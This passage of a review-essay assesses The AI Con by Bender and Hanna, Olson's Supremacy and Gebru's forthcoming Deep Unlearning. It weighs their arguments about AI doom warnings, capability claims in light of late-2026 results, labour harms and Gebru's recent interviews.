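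Their main example is a meeting that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held in late 2023. He opened by asking the guests for their p(doom), the probability that AI will kill everyone, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna object that no data supports such numbers. They call the language of p(doom) a "ruse" that distracts people from daily harms. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The AI Con Quotes*, they write that doomers really mean "existential risk for well-off, white, Western, and able-bodied people".

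They also reject alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. They ask whose values these would be, since ideas of rights and freedoms differ between cultures and change over time. And they think anyone who works on alignment has already conceded that AI development is inevitable.

The question about values is a good one that people who work on alignment have to answer. The point about inevitability is weaker. The hostile reviewer replies that it is worth having a plan in case people develop biological weapons, even if one doesn't think they inevitably will.

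A larger problem with treating warnings as a sales technique is that many of the people who issue them have nothing to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Bender herself says he left so he could talk about the danger. In the interview with The Vocal Fries, Hanna distinguished hardliners like Yudkowsky, who mean what they say, from companies that mention the risk and take the investment anyway. "Con" is a reasonable word for the companies' behaviour, but not for a belief that someone sincerely holds, even if it is mistaken.

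The book also contains evidence against its claim that warnings of doom are good for business. Bender and Hanna quote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by Marc Andreessen, who has invested heavily in AI. His list of what he calls the enemies of progress includes both "existential risk" and "tech ethics", the category in which Bender and Hanna place themselves. Andreessen would have little reason to complain about warnings of doom if they were good for business.

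People who fear a catastrophe do not necessarily neglect present suffering. The hostile reviewer says that effective altruists fund charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries, and points out that an AI that killed everyone would kill the poor too. These points do not excuse Hinton for saying nothing when Google fired Gebru and Mitchell, if that is what happened, but they make it very hard to sustain the charge that doomers care only about rich white people.

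The remaining claim is that talk of doom draws attention away from other subjects. Bender told The Vocal Fries that researchers had already studied the harms of automation for a decade when Schumer's meetings produced a weak report that called for more study. Her complaint about the Senate is fair, but by her own account only one of the meetings was about the probability of doom, so the example does not show that this subject crowded out the others.

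### The capability claims in late 2026

Bender and Hanna wrote the preface in late 2024. They describe language models as "synthetic text extruding machines" that work only with the form of language and have no access to its meaning. In chapter 6 they add that there is no solid evidence that AI research is on a path towards AGI, a goal they say nobody has defined. In May 2025 Hanna told The Vocal Fries that making the models bigger was bringing diminishing returns.

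Events since then have gone against them. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers with nearly the same formula. The determinant needs a manageable number of additions and multiplications even when the grid is large, but the proofs establish that the number of steps the permanent needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

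The checking matters because Bender had anticipated this kind of evidence. Discussing claims that chatbots can solve mathematics olympiad problems, she said that "something that looks like the right form" would never be enough. A proof that Lean accepts does more than look right. Bender might still maintain that the model understood nothing. But in that case, a system without understanding has settled a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for over forty years, and we can infer little about what such systems can do from their lack of understanding.

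Other evidence comes from ordinary work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives a length of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks, for the public models of late 2026. The length is doubling about every 3.6 months. In May 2025, Hanna gave Hendrix an example of AI at work from a Microsoft project, where the coding assistant Copilot had patched a symptom of a bug and a human maintainer was trying to coax it into writing tests. The example was a fair picture of AI at the time, but it was out of date within months.

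METR's tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, unlike the work in many jobs. A model that succeeds half the time also fails half the time. Still, the authors mistakenly treated the faults of the systems they knew as limits on the whole approach.

Some readers had early doubts about this part of the book. In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) agreed that AI is not about to hypnotise anyone, but insisted that it is "definitely a something". Because he did not know what that something was, he could not explain why the hype had lasted or why Mark Zuckerberg had so suddenly joined in. Luke Munn, in a review republished by Scroll.in, called arguing about whether AI is intelligent "a losing move", because in many jobs a simulation of thinking is good enough for the managers who buy it.

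### Labour, data and power

Much of the book's argument does not depend on AI being weak. The undressing apps, for instance, do harm because they work. A New Scientist review, quoted on the book's website, calls many of the book's arguments about harm "compelling – and correct" even if the systems are more powerful than Bender and Hanna suggest.

A case from health care shows why better technology may not help. Bender and Hanna describe a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that American hospitals and insurers applied to about 200 million people to find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Less had been spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated how ill they were. A more accurate prediction of cost would have repeated the mistake. Somebody had to ask whether cost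 was the right thing to predict, which is the sort of question Gebru has long wanted engineers to ask.

Bender and Hanna write that in most cases AI will not replace people's jobs but will make them a lot worse. Their prediction that jobs will survive relies partly on AI remaining unreliable, and is less safe than it was in 2024, but their prediction that jobs will get worse does not rely on this. Publishers Weekly's *The AI Con* (2025) highlights film studios that planned to pay writers a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts, even when the changes amounted to a new script. A studio could try this whether the AI scripts were good or bad.

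The hostile reviewer sees a contradiction here, arguing that a useless machine could not replace writers. But according to a passage in *Best Of Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna's "The AI Con"* (2026), the output only has to convince managers that a job is redundant. A writer can lose the job even if the managers are wrong.

Progress that Bender and Hanna did not expect even strengthens the case against concentrated power. If a handful of companies own systems that can do days of skilled work, it matters more who controls them, whose work they were trained on and who can refuse to use them. Bender and Hanna could have made this argument without insisting that the systems don't work, and it would have held up better.

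### Reviews

Reviewers mostly liked the book, but few mentioned Gebru. The Guardian, in lines quoted on the book's website, found the authors "refreshingly sarcastic". Kirkus Reviews (2025) called the book "refreshingly contrarian" and agreed with it that people who predict doom and people who predict a shining future are both selling something. Publishers Weekly found it convincing but thought it sometimes came close to an "undigested series of anecdotes". Neither Kirkus nor Publishers Weekly names Gebru.

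Walters (2025), in *The ouroboros of hype*, a warm review for the design magazine Eye, mentions Gebru once, as Bender's co-author on the Stochastic Parrots paper. Munn says that Bender co-wrote the paper but doesn't name the other co-authors. Crane discusses TESCREAL without naming Gebru, and the hostile reviewer quotes the sentence about her and Buolamwini only to say that it does not answer his point about human and machine thinking. Readers of these reviews therefore meet her ideas mostly under other people's names. This is odd for a book that owes her so much, though reviewers naturally write about whoever wrote the book.

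*Book Review* (2025), published on LLRX, a website for law librarians, contains the most detailed complaint about tone. The reviewer, a lawyer, thinks the podcast's style "often privileges snark over substance" and that names like "mathy maths" and "stochastic parrot" damage Bender and Hanna's credibility. He sees the pages on eugenics as red herrings. He also objects that Bender and Hanna quote Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI in teaching, without naming him, after promising in the preface to give credit where it is due.

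He is right that the book sometimes uses jokes where it should give evidence, especially about capability. He is less fair in saying that Bender and Hanna confuse older AI with newer systems, because their first chapter separates five kinds of automation, from programs that set bail to chatbots. The tone has not put off everyone. Reading and Walking's *32. Emily M. Bender & Alex Hanna, The AI Con* (2026), by a reader who already disliked generative AI, calls the prose "almost breezy". The reviewer found the book a little out of date by July 2026, but for the opposite reason to the one above. He thought the economic and ecological damage had turned out worse than Bender and Hanna suggested.

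Judith Bishop's *AI will kill us/save us*, in Australian Book Review, reviews *The AI Con* together with Hao's *Empire of AI*. She sees both books as attempts to change the course of AI, Hao's by exposing abuses and Bender and Hanna's by ridiculing and correcting the claims that excuse them. Bishop worked for seventeen years at Appen, one of the data companies Hao criticises, though not in the division Hao describes, and says that what she saw from a distance supports Hao's account. She has no comparable experience bearing on *The AI Con*, which she praises mainly for bringing together, entertainingly, arguments that others had already made.

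Bishop also noticed that both books end with Te Hiku Media, the Māori organisation that built its speech tools with the community's consent. She takes this as a sign that Te Hiku is a genuine alternative to the large companies. It may be one, but the authors know and admire each other's work, and their shared choice may also mean that there are few such examples.

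## Two other accounts: Parmy Olson's Supremacy and Gebru's Deep Unlearning

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, published *Supremacy* in September 2024, eight months before the books by Hao and by Bender and Hanna. It follows the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and it won the Financial Times award for business book of the year. Olson was less involved in Gebru's story than Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, or Hao, who published the first detailed summary of it. Gebru is the most involved, since she is writing about herself in *Deep Unlearning*, due in February 2027.

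### Olson on the Stochastic Parrots paper

Olson describes Gebru and Mitchell's work together at Google and how the paper came about. She treats both women's departures as firings. Her assessment of the paper is less favorable than those in the 2025 books. She writes that it mainly assembled existing research and became famous because of the firings.

Gebru and her co-authors could accept the point about existing research, since they had set out to write a survey. Simonite reported that many of the AI researchers who shared the draft in December 2020 found it neither controversial nor particularly remarkable. But a survey can be useful without being original, and this one traced several known problems to the size of the models just as companies were deciding to build much larger ones.

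Olson is probably right about the firings too, though they don't account for all of the paper's fame. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. By then millions of people had a reason to want a name for systems like ChatGPT, and many of them had probably never heard of the dispute at Google.

If the paper contained little that was new, Gebru's case looks more like a company turning a modest article into a scandal by trying to keep its name off it than like the suppression of a dangerous finding. Hao encourages the second reading with her chapter title, "Science in Captivity".

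### Doom and recycling

Olson is closer to Gebru on warnings that AI may destroy humanity, which she compares to the plastics industry's promotion of recycling. Plastics companies encouraged the public to recycle for decades, although recyclers could not profitably process most plastic. The campaigns made waste look like a problem for households and reduced the pressure on companies to make less plastic. By analogy, an AI company that talks about a future catastrophe looks responsible, and politicians pay less attention to what it is selling now.

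Gebru had made much the same argument the year before. She told Fortune (2023) that describing a language model as super-powerful and unpredictable shifts the blame for its effects from the people who build it for profit to the tool itself. She called such talk "extremely distracting". Olson's book therefore shows that the distraction argument has support outside Gebru's circle of friends and co-authors.

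The comparison with plastics is only partly convincing. Recycling campaigns reassured people that they could go on buying plastic, whereas company leaders who warn of extinction are telling people that the product might kill them. Nearly all of the plastics industry also promoted recycling, while the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have mostly played down the risk of extinction, and the warnings have come mainly from the leaders of specialised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The analogy works better for a narrower claim, that a company will favour whichever remedy costs it least today. Showing that would require looking at which laws each company supported and opposed, not just at what its chief executive said about extinction.

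### What the publishers say about Deep Unlearning

*Deep Unlearning* comes out in the United States on 16 February 2027, and Foyles lists the British edition for 2 March. The American subtitle is "The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist". Rarewaves, another British shop, lists the subtitle as "My journey from AI idealist to tech realist", which makes the same change of mind sound much milder.

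*Deep Unlearning* has not yet been published, and the main evidence of its contents is Simon & Schuster's promotional page, which calls it "part memoir and part manifesto". It starts with Gebru's childhood in Ethiopia, her flight from the war with Eritrea that began in 1998, and her long effort to obtain refugee status. She loved mathematics and science partly because she believed they were objective, and so safe from the injustice she saw elsewhere. She gradually lost that belief at school near Boston, at Stanford, and in jobs at Apple, Microsoft and Google. During her doctorate, her adviser was compiling some of the enormous datasets on which modern AI depends, so she saw up close the kind of data collection she later criticised.

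This differs from the story in the 2025 books. Hao introduces Gebru in 2015, when she is already angry about OpenAI, and Bender and Hanna mostly use her ideas without telling her story. If the publisher's description is accurate, Gebru presents herself as someone who trusted the field and lost that trust only through experience. Her exit from Google would then be the last of several disappointments, which would answer readers who assume she joined the company looking for a fight.

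The publishers give slightly different reasons for Google's firing of Gebru. Simon & Schuster says it was for raising the alarm about bias, while Verso Books, on its page for *Deep Unlearning*, says it was for co-writing the Stochastic Parrots paper. Neither blurb mentions the conditions she set for staying or her email to the women's mailing list. At 288 pages, the book has room for both, and only Gebru can say what she expected to happen when she wrote that she would leave. In an Instagram post quoted by the literary magazine Brittle Paper, she said that her editors had cut 50,000 words.

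Verso describes the manifesto as an attack on billionaires such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who pursue AGI as a "machine god" while exploiting workers, using up resources and centralising power. The book instead offers a "community-rooted, distributed system that serves actual human needs". The phrase could describe DAIR or Te Hiku Media, but it leaves out who would pay for such a system and whether it would replace general models or exist alongside them. Hao's epilogue also left that second question unanswered.

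The only professional review so far seems to be a starred one in Publishers Weekly, which Verso quotes briefly. The reviewer calls the book a "potent debut" and credits Gebru with "valuable firsthand experience and a forceful moral clarity". Publishers quote the most favorable sentences, so we can't tell from the extract whether the reviewer had reservations, as the magazine did about *The AI Con*. The endorsements on the same page are even warmer, and also mostly about Gebru's courage and her life. One endorser says that she "names names". If she does, other people who were present will be able to confirm or dispute her account.

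### Interviews and an award in 2026

Gebru has described her current views more fully in interviews. In a June *Scientific American* interview titled *Timnit Gebru*, she said AI research had become "corporate-driven and sloppy". She complained of poor documentation, a lack of transparency, and researchers who test a model on the data they trained it on. Such a model may score well because the answers were in its training data.

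This is a serious problem for many published scores, but it can't explain the strongest results. An AI system could not have copied a proof of VP ≠ VNP from its training data, because no such proof existed before November 2026.

She also gave a reason for disliking large models that the 2025 books hardly mention. Computer science attracted her because it resembled solving puzzles, such as how to do a task with the least time or memory. A brute-force method is simple and wasteful, and the pleasure is in finding a clever one. In her view, companies now do the opposite by asking what they could achieve with all the data and chips in the world, and "you cannot innovate that way". This is an appealing account of her taste, and it suggests that she objects to size partly as an engineer. But it has done badly as a prediction, because very large models have since produced new mathematics. Big companies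 also care about efficiency, as Google's reply to Strubell's carbon estimates showed.

Her example of the better way was Te Hiku Media, which built its own small computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. She said DAIR has tried to adopt some of Te Hiku's practices. Hao's account of the organisation is mainly about consent, but the cluster also matters because a community that controls its data but rents its computers still depends on the companies it wants to be free of.

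In August, on the American news programme Democracy Now!, Gebru returned to an argument from the 2021 paper. The internet "represents hegemonic views", she said in *Deep Unlearning* (2026), and even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

On 30 September she received one of four Right Livelihood Awards, often called the "alternative Nobel". According to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026), a Swedish-German philanthropist founded the prize in 1980, and this year's winners came from 200 nominations. The citation, in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026), honours her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency". It does not mention Google, bias or the Stochastic Parrots paper. The foundation scheduled the ceremony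 for 1 December in Stockholm. The award shows that her reputation now extends well beyond computer science, but it recognises work towards a just and peaceful world and is not evidence for or against her claims about what language models can do.

The day after the announcement she was back on the programme. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

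### Whether her position has moved

Gebru's position has hardly changed since well before the 2025 books. She told Fortune in 2023 that "A.I. is not magic". In November 2026 she told the journalist Gil Duran on his podcast that she was still telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". In the same interview, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she summed up the latest warnings as "the same old, same old, basically, with more money". In Scientific American she called for research money that doesn't come from companies or the military, as she had two weeks after leaving Google.

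Gebru has become more direct about the motives she sees behind the warnings. She told Duran that they contain a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. Hao says much the same about companies that promise heaven and threaten hell. Gebru also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change. He replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could.

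She told the story to show that rich men have been repeating this for over a decade. It also counts against the idea that the warnings are just marketing, because in 2015 ChatGPT was seven years away and Musk gave the same answer in conversation as in public. Gebru seems partly to accept that the warnings are more than marketing. When Duran suggested that such people see themselves as heroes in a cosmic struggle, she replied that they want to save the world. That puts her closer to Hao, who thinks many of the believers are sincere, than to the title of *The AI Con*.

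Her explanation is weaker when it turns to the stock market. She told Duran that AI leaders had been amplifying talk of doom ahead of share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. Both claims could be true, perhaps of different companies, but her theory is very hard to test if warnings of doom count as self-interested whether or not a company sells shares.

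When reporters ask how she knows that there are no machine gods, Gebru answers that she is the wrong person to ask. She has a point, because people who announce a godlike machine ought to supply the evidence. But "faulty, unreliable" no longer adequately describes systems that can prove VP ≠ VNP. She gave these interviews and finished the book before the November proofs, so the book is unlikely to discuss them.

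Her argument about liability has held up much better. In 2023 she objected that companies blame the tool for what they have built, and in 2026 she objected that they want to escape existing laws. Neither objection depends on the systems being weak, and both matter more as the systems improve.
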